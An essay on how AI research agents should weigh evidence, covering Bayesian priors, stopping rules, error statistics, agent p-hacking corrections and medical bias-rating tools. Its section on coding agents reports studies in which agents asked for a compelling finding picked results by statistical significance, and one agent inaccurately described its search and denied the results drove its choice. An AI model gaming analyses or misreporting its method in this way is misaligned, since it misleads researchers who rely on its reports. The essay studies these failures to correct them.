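The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to make Bayesian belief the entire target for a type of system they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the system should favour theories that fit the data and have short descriptions, and track its uncertainty about which theory is right. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal into a formal argument about safety. Their system would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own.

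A fixed set of data and a prior over possible causal models of the world determine a posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each statement given the data. A neural network learns to approximate this posterior. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the network estimates how likely each one is.

Most text records what people said, which may be false, so the designers would rewrite it before training. For example, the data would include the fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. The acceleration itself would be a hypothesis, and the system would have to estimate its probability. Training the system to separate what people say from what is true is meant to prevent the sycophancy that preference learning can produce.

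Developers must also never choose between versions of the system based on what happens after they release its answers. Rewarding predictions that come true could favour a system that makes its own predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues call a system trained without such rewards disinterested, in a sense close to Merton's. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous system is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of training error, and the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them.

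They also answer several objections to the design:

- **Rare facts:** Outside mathematics and experimental science, nearly all the data would be records of what people said, so the system might never learn to judge the claims themselves. Bengio and colleagues would make the Explainer treat the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why someone made it. They expect true claims to explain the data better but accept that experiments must confirm this.
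- **Computing cost:** Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a problem this large. The system would leave a safety margin and decline to answer when it is too uncertain.
- **Hidden beliefs:** The network might hold beliefs that it can't express in sentences. Having to state its intermediate steps helps, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

As a specification of scientific norms, the proposal leaves important decisions to people. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the data must achieve but not how to do it. Designers would also have to decide which scientific statements count as established fact, and Thais and colleagues' norm of coherence has the same difficulty. The guarantee concerns agreement with the posterior, so if the prior or the data are poor, the system can be honest in this sense and still be wrong.

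### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a belief but not what the initial belief should be. With a Bayes factor of 2.2, a district that starts at 20% ends at 35%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 69%. Both districts have followed the rule equally well, but they may still make different decisions about the programme.

An agent that reports only the Bayes factor, and lets each reader supply a starting point, usually still has to choose a prior. "Tutoring works" covers many possible effects, so the probability it gives the data is an average over those effects, weighted by the prior. Suppose the estimated effect is 2.17 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 2 standard errors, the Bayes factor is about 2.9 to 1 in favour of an effect. With a spread of 30, it is about 2.9 to 1 against,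 because most of the effects this prior allows are far larger than the one observed.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to derive priors from logic. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three days. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are eight possible histories. Carnap rejected the prior that gives each history the same probability because, although it looks neutral, it makes learning from experience impossible. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is still one half, and the same would be true after a thousand.

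He preferred to give the same probability to each possible number of tasty bowls, from none to three, and to divide it equally among the histories with that number. Three tasty bowls then have probability 1/4, and two tasty bowls followed by a bad one have probability 1/12. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is 3/4. This prior also looks neutral, but it gives a different answer.

Carnap later described a family of rules. If s of n bowls were tasty, the chance that the next is tasty is (s + λ/2) / (n + λ), where a larger λ makes expectations change more slowly with experience. After two bowls, both tasty, the chance is 75% if λ is 2 and 55% if λ is 20. Logic doesn't determine λ, so anyone using the formula as a target would have to choose it.

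More data can reduce the disagreement. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results showing that, under weak conditions and with a suitable prior, the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate. The choice of prior may hardly matter in a field with millions of measurements, but it matters a great deal in a single study of one school district.

### Which hypotheses, and in what language

Those results also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Suppose the district considers only two hypotheses, that tutoring works and that it has no effect, but the tutored pupils also sat an easier test. Bayes' rule will raise the probability that tutoring works, and nothing in the calculation will show that an explanation is missing. Bengio and colleagues require at least one correct model in their set. They consider this reasonable because their models can be computer programs of any length.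 In practice, though, the system would average over a small number of statements that the Explainer suggests, so the correct explanation could still be missing.

The language in which people state hypotheses also matters, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rule "expect the pattern to continue" therefore predicts both that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and that they will be blue.

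Simplicity alone is not a reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because which word is simpler depends on the language. If a language has basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, then "green" needs the longer definition: grue if first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that people should extend the patterns they have successfully extended in the past, which gives custom a role that no formula about the data can replace.

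In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives "simpler" an exact meaning. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the data and halved its weight for every additional bit of length. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. On a machine with a built-in instruction for grue, the grue hypothesis is short. If changing machines adds 20 bits to one theory and none to its rival, the odds between them change by a factor of about a million.

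Defenders of Solomonoff's approach argue that description lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the data, so enough data will overcome the difference. But that amount can be arbitrarily large, and a research agent has limited data. Scientist AI has the same problem, since Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. Ordinary programming languages are a sensible choice because they have no instruction for grue, but choosing them for that reason relies on a judgement about which patterns are natural.

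### No free lunch

Perhaps no formula that uses only data can fill these gaps. The best-known argument for this is the set of "no-free-lunch" theorems that the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. In the oatmeal example, a learning rule is any method of guessing the next bowl from the earlier ones, and there are 128 such rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So averaged over all the histories, each rule is wrong half the time, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

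Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a standard method, holds back some data and keeps the model that predicts that data best. By his argument, this is no more formally justified than keeping the model that predicts it worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that without assumptions about the world, there is no basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

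Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's result depends on counting every history equally in the average. They argue that this amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, the same prior that Carnap rejected, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for the assumption. They accept the weaker conclusion that every method using only data will fail in some situation where another method would have succeeded.

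They point out that many standard methods are meant to use a model as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses, sometimes with a prior, that expresses what the user assumes about the problem. Such a method should be judged by how well it does given that model. By this standard, keeping the model that predicts best is clearly better than keeping the one that predicts worst. Similarly, anyone who believes their prior should expect Bayes' rule to give the best predictions.

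The formulas can be used as targets if the specification includes the model. "Update by Bayes' rule" is incomplete until someone with knowledge of the field specifies the prior and the hypotheses. They will need reasons for their choices, and those reasons will rest on earlier evidence and further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this regress and don't claim to end it. They note only that scientists ordinarily defend specific assumptions about the problem at hand and don't need a general principle about the uniformity of nature.

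### Whether induction has universal rules

The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any universal rule of induction exists. He compares two arguments with the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The first is good because samples of a chemical element generally share their melting point, while the second is bad because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton holds that facts about the subject, rather than the form of the argument, justify an inductive inference.

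Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that Bayes' rule is among the schemes Norton rejects as universal. They think general rules can withstand his criticism if they take local assumptions as an input. A Bayesian could handle Norton's example by starting with a strong belief that samples of an element are alike and a weak belief that samples of wax are. Norton would reply that the facts about elements and wax alone then justify the inference. His view faces the same regress, since people learned those facts by induction too. Some philosophers also object that scientists have made good inferences in fields where they had almost no background facts.

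The transfer results from EDB-Bio fit the view that much of good inference is local. The classifiers' probability scale transferred to a new field, but their ability to tell which hypotheses were likely did not. This doesn't prove Norton right, because training on a hundred fields might produce a more general skill than training on two.

The disagreement would change how a developer instructs an agent predicting whether tutoring will work in a second district. Following Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the developer could tell it to state its hypotheses and prior, apply Bayes' rule, and report how much the answer changes under other reasonable priors. Following Norton, the developer would tell it to name the facts that make the second district similar to the first, such as the pupils' ages and the tutors' training. An agent can do both. A program can check the arithmetic in the first report, but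 only someone who knows about schools can judge whether the second report names the right facts.

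## Rival theories of what counts as evidence

A tester tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails. Under the usual rules, whether this is significant evidence that the coin favours heads depends on when the tester had planned to stop. Lindley and Phillips (1976) used a problem of this kind in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* to argue for Bayesian statistics.

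### One result, two p-values

If the tester planned twelve tosses, the results at least as favourable to heads are those with three tails or fewer. Twelve tosses of a fair coin can produce 4,096 equally likely sequences. One has no tails, 12 have one, 66 have two and 220 have three. The one-sided p-value is therefore 299/4096, or about 0.073.

Now suppose the tester planned to stop at the third tail. The results at least as favourable to heads are those in which the third tail took twelve or more tosses, which happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 do, so the p-value is 67/2048, or about 0.033. At the 5% level, this tester has a significant result and the other doesn't, although both saw the same tosses.

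The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. If the coin lands heads with probability q, the likelihood is 220q⁹(1 − q)³ under the first plan and 55q⁹(1 − q)³ under the second, where the last toss has to be a tail. The 220 and the 55 cancel in the ratio of the likelihoods for any two values of q. Under either plan, the data are therefore 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair coin. A Bayesian who starts by thinking the two coins equally likely ends up 83% confident in the biased coin under both plans.

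The same arithmetic applies when a research agent compares twelve pairs of similar pupils, with one pupil in each pair tutored, and finds the tutored pupil ahead in nine. If the log shows that the agent kept adding pairs until it reached the third in which the tutored pupil was not ahead, the developer has to decide whether that should change the agent's conclusion.

### Three answers

Bayesians say that a researcher's plan for when to stop collecting data should not affect what counts as evidence. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihoods of the hypotheses for the observed data contain all the evidence in those data. Their best argument is that the alternative makes evidence depend on things that never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes a researcher who tests whether a woman can taste if the milk or the tea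 went into the cup first. The woman gets five cups right and the sixth wrong. With a fixed plan of six cups, the researcher can't reject the hypothesis of guessing at the 5% level. If the researcher had been ready to stop early for a snack, she could reject it with the same results, even though she never took the break.

The statistician Allan Birnbaum offered a proof of the likelihood principle in 1962. One of its premises is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one actually run matters. The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes the proof.

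Likelihoodists, such as Ian Hacking, A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, also ignore the stopping rule, but they refuse to give hypotheses probabilities. For them, data support one hypothesis over another if the data are more probable under the first. An agent that follows this view reports the ratio of 4.8 and leaves the prior to the reader, which keeps the evidence separate from anyone's opinion. But someone can always invent a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly. "The coin was rigged to produce exactly this sequence" makes the data 4,096 times as probable as a fair coin does. A Bayesian would give that hypothesis a tiny prior, but a likelihoodist has to accept that the data support it strongly and then explain that support is not a reason for belief.

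Mayo's own position is error statistics, which judges evidence by how often the method that produced it would mislead. According to Mayo (2024), a claim is warranted only if someone has done a fair amount to find and rule out the ways it could be wrong. She calls this severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and probably would not have if it were false.

Repeated looks at the data weaken a test in this sense. An agent that checks for significance at five equally spaced points, and stops as soon as it finds it, will report a false effect about 14% of the time, even if each check uses a 5% threshold. With no limit on the number of looks, it will eventually find a significant result even when there is no effect. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo argues that a stopping rule changes how well the test can actually detect a mistake, in reply to the complaint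 that evidence shouldn't depend on a researcher's intentions. She compares this to the search for the Higgs particle, where physicists had to allow for all the places where a chance bump could have appeared.

Bayesians answer that a tester can't reliably mislead them just by continuing to collect data. A fair coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever producing a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the 75% coin, however long the tester continues. But this protection depends on the prior. With a flat prior over all possible effects, a Bayesian's 95% interval matches the ordinary confidence interval in simple cases, and a patient researcher can keep collecting data until it excludes zero. Regulators have tended to want Bayesian trials to control error rates as well. Mayo (2023) quotes a complaint from a radiation oncology paper that this requirement deprives Bayesian trials of "many of their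 philosophical advantages".

The three positions lead to different instructions for an agent:

| Position | Record | Report | Refrain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | The hypotheses, the prior and all the data | Posterior probabilities, and how they change under other priors | Adjusting the conclusion for the stopping rule |
| Likelihoodist | The hypotheses compared and all the data | The likelihood ratio for each comparison | Giving any hypothesis a probability |
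| Error-statistical | The stopping rule and every test, run or planned | The error rate of the whole procedure | Claiming support from a test that would probably have succeeded anyway |

Sometimes the stopping rule matters to everyone. If the agent stopped because schools began withdrawing pupils who were doing badly, the decision to stop is evidence about tutoring, and a Bayesian would include it in the likelihood.

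### Predicting and fitting

A related dispute is about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when it was stated before the data were examined. Suppose one agent searches the tutoring data, notices that only pupils taught in the morning improved, and explains that children concentrate better early in the day. Another agent states the same hypothesis before opening the file, then finds that the data fit it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a successful prediction deserves special weight, while John Stuart Mill thought that it mainly impressed the uninformed.

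Bayes' rule has no term for when a hypothesis was proposed, so on a strict reading Mill was right. But timing can be indirect evidence. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses in advance. Most people would trust that person's prediction for the next toss, but not the prediction of someone who had seen the 99 results first. The correct predictions suggest that the predictor has a reliable method.

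Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that the danger of fitting a hypothesis to data after seeing them is overfitting, where the hypothesis matches accidents of one dataset that won't recur. They see no further advantage in prediction if a reader can check that no overfitting took place. Mayo would ask whether the agent would have found a similar explanation whatever the data looked like. An agent free to try the time of day, class size, age and dozens of other variables probably would have.

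Preregistration lets others check that the plan came before the data. It gives an error statistician a fixed procedure with a calculable error rate, and it shows a Bayesian that nobody chose the hypothesis or the prior to suit the result. A preregistered plan can still be poor, and researchers can still explore as long as they label the exploration. When the researcher is an AI agent, the developer can enforce this order by having the scaffold withhold the outcome data until the agent has submitted its plan.

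### What to do about 0.05

Statisticians also disagree about whether to have a significance threshold at all. Mayo, among others, would keep one because a test needs some results that would count against the claim, and researchers should name those results beforehand.

In 2018, a group of 72 researchers led by Daniel Benjamin proposed lowering the p-value threshold for new discoveries to 0.005, partly on Bayesian grounds. Under fairly general assumptions, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis (the hypothesis of no effect) is at most −1/(e · p · ln p), which is about 2.5 when p is 0.05 and about 14 when p is 0.005. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should justify a threshold for each study, since mistakes are more serious in some studies than in others.

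Others would drop thresholds. Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* quotes the Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who say that verdicts of significance "carry no inductive meaning at all". The best-known support for their view is Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), which showed that a result can be significant at 5% while the null hypothesis is 95% probable. This happens when the prior is wide, like the one with a spread of 30 standard errors that turned the tutoring result into evidence against an effect. With a spread of 130 standard errors, which is possible when the dataset is very large, a just-significant estimate raises the probability of zero effect from 50% to 95%.

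P-values and posterior probabilities conflict most sharply when the null hypothesis is a single point. Casella and Berger (1987) showed that the two can agree when the null covers a range, such as "tutoring does nothing or does harm".

The significance threshold matters less than the number of attempts for an agent that can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon. If there is no real effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gives a p-value below 0.005 is 39%. A lower threshold helps only if someone also controls the agent's search.

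### Agents that see the data first

The search is hard to control because agents usually read the data before they settle on a hypothesis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) illustrates what this does to p-values with an agent that chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. If there is no effect, the p-value falls below 0.05 in 9.75% of the cases where the agent picks the first analysis, almost twice as often as it should, even if the agent did not intend to mislead anyone.

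Their correction uses the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. It multiplies the reported p-value by a ratio:

corrected p = p × (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this low or lower) / (overall chance of choosing it)

To estimate the ratio, the researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's original code on each to see whether the analysis looks at least as good as it did originally, or worse. The researcher then gives each subsample to a fresh agent with the original prompt and counts how often it chooses the same analysis.

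In one application, an agent received survey data from 46 countries, and a fictional pro-immigration think tank asked it for the most compelling finding. The agent tried six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest estimate, which linked immigration to lower support for helping the unemployed (p = 0.0123). Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The ratio was 2.42, and the corrected p-value was about 0.030. The original agent had described its search as a check on breadth and denied that the results drove its choice.

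Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and asked GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, for a compelling, defensible finding. They repeated this on data from three published studies, after replacing the real treatment with a random or imaginary one, and on simulated data with a real effect on employment. The table gives the share of results that were significant at the 5% level.

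| Data | Agent's own p-value | After the correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Published studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but it missed many real effects that a test chosen in advance would have detected. So a researcher who knows what to test should still specify the test beforehand. The correction also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 further runs of the agent for each analysis.

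The request for something compelling clearly pressured the agent. Three stronger models reported false effects in 54–88% of cases under the same request. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of choosing by statistical significance, and it declined to lead with the smallest p-value in its run on the full dataset.

Agents often try to correct for trying many analyses, but they count only the ones they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, the model's count varied from 6 to 194. A valid count must also include the analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different, which the log of a single run doesn't contain.

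The method works only if the agent reports accurately what it did, its habits of selection are similar on small and large samples, and it chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of the 99 simulated cases without an effect, no fresh agent repeated the original choice. The method also doesn't cover cases where a person sees the results and rewrites the prompt.

It serves a different purpose from the m-value of Miao and colleagues, which compares a result with those from other plausible analyses of the same data. The immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was not unusual among such analyses, even though the agent was more likely to choose it when it looked significant.

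The replay correction belongs with error statistics, because it depends on what the agent would have done with data that nobody observed. A Bayesian would rather change the analysis so that the agent estimates the effects on all the outcomes in one model, with a prior that expects most of them to be small. One striking result would then shrink towards the rest. That instruction removes the need to know why the agent chose its headline result, but it requires a defensible prior for every outcome.

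### Trying to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to focus on finding ways a claim could fail. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must face tests that could refute it. Each failed test rules out a wrong program when an agent writes software, but when it reanalyses a fixed dataset, each new model tends to add another plausible explanation, and only a new experiment can eliminate the wrong ones. They would therefore treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Publishers would ask for analyses that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Agents have made such attempts easy, so authors have less excuse for leaving them out.

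Fa and Culjak illustrate the problem with two agents that analyzed the same American health survey. They asked the first for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the second for evidence of no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices. The first found that symptoms fell by 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no change (p = 0.855).

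The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had mainly found a less precise analysis. This is a problem for the proposal too, because an agent told to break a claim can do so by choosing a weak test. A specification that rewards refutation would also have to require a test capable of detecting a real effect.

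### Evidence that allows for stopping early

Error control doesn't always require a fixed plan for when to stop. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the coin example, an e-value can start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.5 for each head and by 0.5 for each tail. Each multiplier is the probability of that result under the 75% coin divided by its probability under the fair coin. If the coin is fair, the multiplier averages 1, so no stopping rule can push the average score above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would give an average above 1.

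Nine heads and three tails give a score of 4.8, the same as the likelihood ratio, under either stopping rule. Likelihoodists and error statisticians can therefore accept the same number, though for different reasons. But the standard is stricter. The score is far below 20, so the tester who stopped at the third tail no longer has a significant result. The tester also has to choose the 75% alternative before seeing the tosses.

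*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, an agent system built on this idea. One agent proposes a test of some consequence of the null hypothesis, and a second writes the code and obtains a p-value. The first is given the column names and the earlier p-values but none of the raw data, so it can't tailor a test to a pattern it has noticed there. The system converts each p-value to an e-value with a formula that amounts to 1/(2√p) in the paper's example. It multiplies the e-values and stops when the product reaches 10, which corresponds to a 10% error rate, or when it runs out of permitted tests.

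The first test of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune protein had a p-value of 1, which cut the score to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the score to 2.67. The third failed to run. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the score to 30.8, enough to reject the null hypothesis. A single test would have needed a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the threshold of 10.

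Huang and colleagues scrambled real datasets to create false hypotheses and ran POPPER on three benchmarks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. POPPER accepted 8–10% of the false hypotheses and 58–64% of the true ones. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, accepted 17–31% of the false ones. Huang and colleagues write that POPPER's false acceptance rate stays below the nominal 10% throughout. Their table shows 10.3% on one benchmark, but the excess is well within the variation between runs.

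The guarantee holds only if the agents choose tests that examine something that follows from the null hypothesis, and only if each p-value they produce is valid. When the team removed the component that checks relevance, the false acceptance rate on one benchmark rose from 8% to 34%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78%.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the claim that interests the researcher. It can validate that claim or leave it unvalidated, but never declares it false. Fa and Culjak welcome the system as a step towards their standard, but object that its experiments have so far only analysed existing databases, so it can't yet settle questions that need new measurements.

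### What every camp would have an agent disclose

All three camps need the complete data and every analysis. An error statistician uses them to work out how often the procedure would give misleading results. Bayesians and likelihoodists need them because hidden analyses change the likelihood of the reported result, as in the tutoring report. The stopping rule is irrelevant to a Bayesian only if the agent hides nothing and the decision to stop adds no information beyond the data. A reader needs the log to check both conditions. The log should also show which hypotheses the agent formed before it saw the data.

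An agent with the twelve pairs of pupils could satisfy everyone with a short report. The agent would state that the tutored pupil was ahead in nine pairs, that it had planned to stop at the third failure, and that the p-value under this plan is 0.033. It would also state that the data are 4.8 times as probable if the tutored pupil has a 75% chance of being ahead in each pair as they are if the chance is 50%.

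The developer still has to decide whether the agent may add more pairs if the result is unclear. A Bayesian specification lets the agent continue, but an error-statistical one first requires a rule that accounts for the extra look at the data, such as a running e-value, and the agent may have to collect more data to reach the same conclusion.

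## Written research standards and the judgement they leave open

Medical reviewers have to judge evidence without waiting for statisticians to settle these disputes, and they have written detailed instructions for doing it. Many use RoB 2 to decide whether a trial's result is likely to be biased, and GRADE to decide how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. These documents are a good place to check whether scientists have already written their norms down well enough to guide an AI system.

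### One trial under RoB 2

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for rating the risk of bias in randomised trials. The tool comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. *RoB 2* defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. A rater assesses one result at a time across five domains, answering a few "signalling questions" in each with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm then converts the answers into a proposed verdict for each domain of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The worst domain generally sets the overall verdict.

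Suppose the school district runs a trial that randomly assigns 200 pupils to tutoring and 200 to ordinary lessons. The tutored pupils finish 0.22 standard deviations ahead, with a p-value of 0.03. The table applies the questions to this trial, using the wording in Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*.

| Domain | Facts of the trial | Verdict |
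|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer drew the list, and an outside office kept it hidden until each pupil had enrolled | Low |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Everyone knew who was getting tutoring, and 30 families in the untutored group hired private tutors | Low or high |
| Missing results | 388 of the 400 pupils sat the final test | Low |
| Measurement | A machine marked the same test for everyone | Low |
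| Choice of reported result | The team finished its analysis plan before it saw any scores, and followed it | Low |

The private tutors are harder to judge, because the rater has to decide whether the families hired them "because of the trial context". If the families would have hired them without a trial, the answer is no, and the domain is at low risk. If they hired them because losing the draw made them feel unlucky, the answer is yes, and the rater then considers whether the private lessons affected the scores and whether both groups had them equally. The lessons probably did affect the scores, and only the group that lost the draw had them, so the domain and the whole result are at high risk. The rater's guess about the parents' motives, which trial reports seldom record, therefore determines whether the domain gets the best rating or the worst.

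Higgins and colleagues leave similar gaps on other questions. They suggest that results from 95% of participants will "often be sufficient" for an outcome like a test score. They write that "it is not possible to specify a precise rule" for how many participants a team can analyse in the wrong group before it matters. They also let raters assume that an experienced trials unit randomised properly even if its paper gives no details. That is a sensible use of a track record, but it is in tension with Merton's norm that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it.

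Reviewers can also overrule the algorithm if they give reasons. In the Cochrane handbook's *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) stress the word "judgement" and tell reviewers to check each proposed verdict and change it if they think that is appropriate.

### From one trial to a body of evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome, using four levels. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of stroke rehabilitation, summarises them. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while "very low" means they think the two are probably substantially different.

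Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which the researchers didn't assign the treatment, usually starts at low. Reviewers then move the rating down for any of five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- studies that disagree with one another
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
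- imprecise estimates
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Reviewers can raise the certainty rating of evidence if the effect is large, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely remaining biases would have hidden the effect.

If the tutoring trial is the only evidence, its rating starts at high. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.42 standard deviations, so the benefit could be trivial or substantial. Many reviewers would take off a level for imprecision, depending on the smallest benefit they think worth having. A reviewer who worries about the private tutors would take off another level. If the pupils were all aged ten and the district wants to tutor teenagers, some would take off a third. Careful reviewers could therefore finish anywhere from high to very low, although each would have to record which levels they took off and why.

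*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (2023) explains that guideline panels take the ratings for all the important outcomes and use a separate process to reach a recommendation, so the rating alone doesn't determine what the district should do.

### A bare number

Particle physicists have a much shorter standard for announcing a discovery. The signal must be at least five standard deviations, or five sigma, above what they would expect without the new particle. Five sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. The tutoring result is at 2.2 sigma.

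Physicists can agree that a result exceeds the five-sigma threshold and still disagree about whether the calculation left something out. In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving from the CERN laboratory about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The result was about six sigma, but most physicists didn't believe it. The team later traced the early arrival mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which its calculation hadn't allowed for because nobody knew about the fault.

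RoB 2, a tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials, requires raters to consider how a measurement might have gone wrong. The five-sigma threshold used in particle physics doesn't include this check, so it is left to whoever calculates the figure. An AI system could apply the threshold correctly and still report a false result, such as neutrinos travelling faster than light, because of an undetected measurement error.

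### Measuring agreement

If a standard is precise, different people who apply it to the same study should reach the same verdict. Simple percentages exaggerate their agreement, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 studies into biased and unbiased, each calls half of them biased, and they agree on 70. If they had guessed, they would both have said "biased" for about 25 studies and "unbiased" for another 25, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters. Researchers often call agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to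 0.60 and substantial up to 0.80.

Kappa can be surprisingly low when one verdict is much more common than the other, as *Content reporting of exercise interventions in rotator cuff disease trials* notes. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 studies and each calls 50 biased, kappa is 0.80. If they agree just as often but each calls only 10 biased, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Kappa values from different sets of studies are therefore only roughly comparable. Kappa also measures consistency, not accuracy.

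### How far reviewers agree

Agreement on RoB 2 is low. *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which four raters assessed the main outcome of 70 trials. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.16, although the raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome. Agreement on randomisation was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45. On deviations from the intended treatment, where the tutoring trial had problems, kappa was 0.04 for trials assessed on the effect of being assigned to a treatment.

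More specific instructions helped in a later study. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, followed four raters through a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, kappa for the overall verdict was −0.15. The raters then discussed their differences and wrote instructions for answering the questions in that review, which took about 40 hours. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven, and the time per trial fell from 168 minutes to 41. Practice may explain part of the gain, since no comparison group practised without the new instructions. The instructions also apply only to cannabis and multiple sclerosis, so a developer seeking the same improvement elsewhere would need new ones for each topic.

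Agreement within a team may not extend to outsiders. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the two groups' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials, made with the original version of the tool. Kappa was 0.02. In 45 cases, the Cochrane reviewers rated a trial at high risk of bias and the external reviewers rated the risk unclear.

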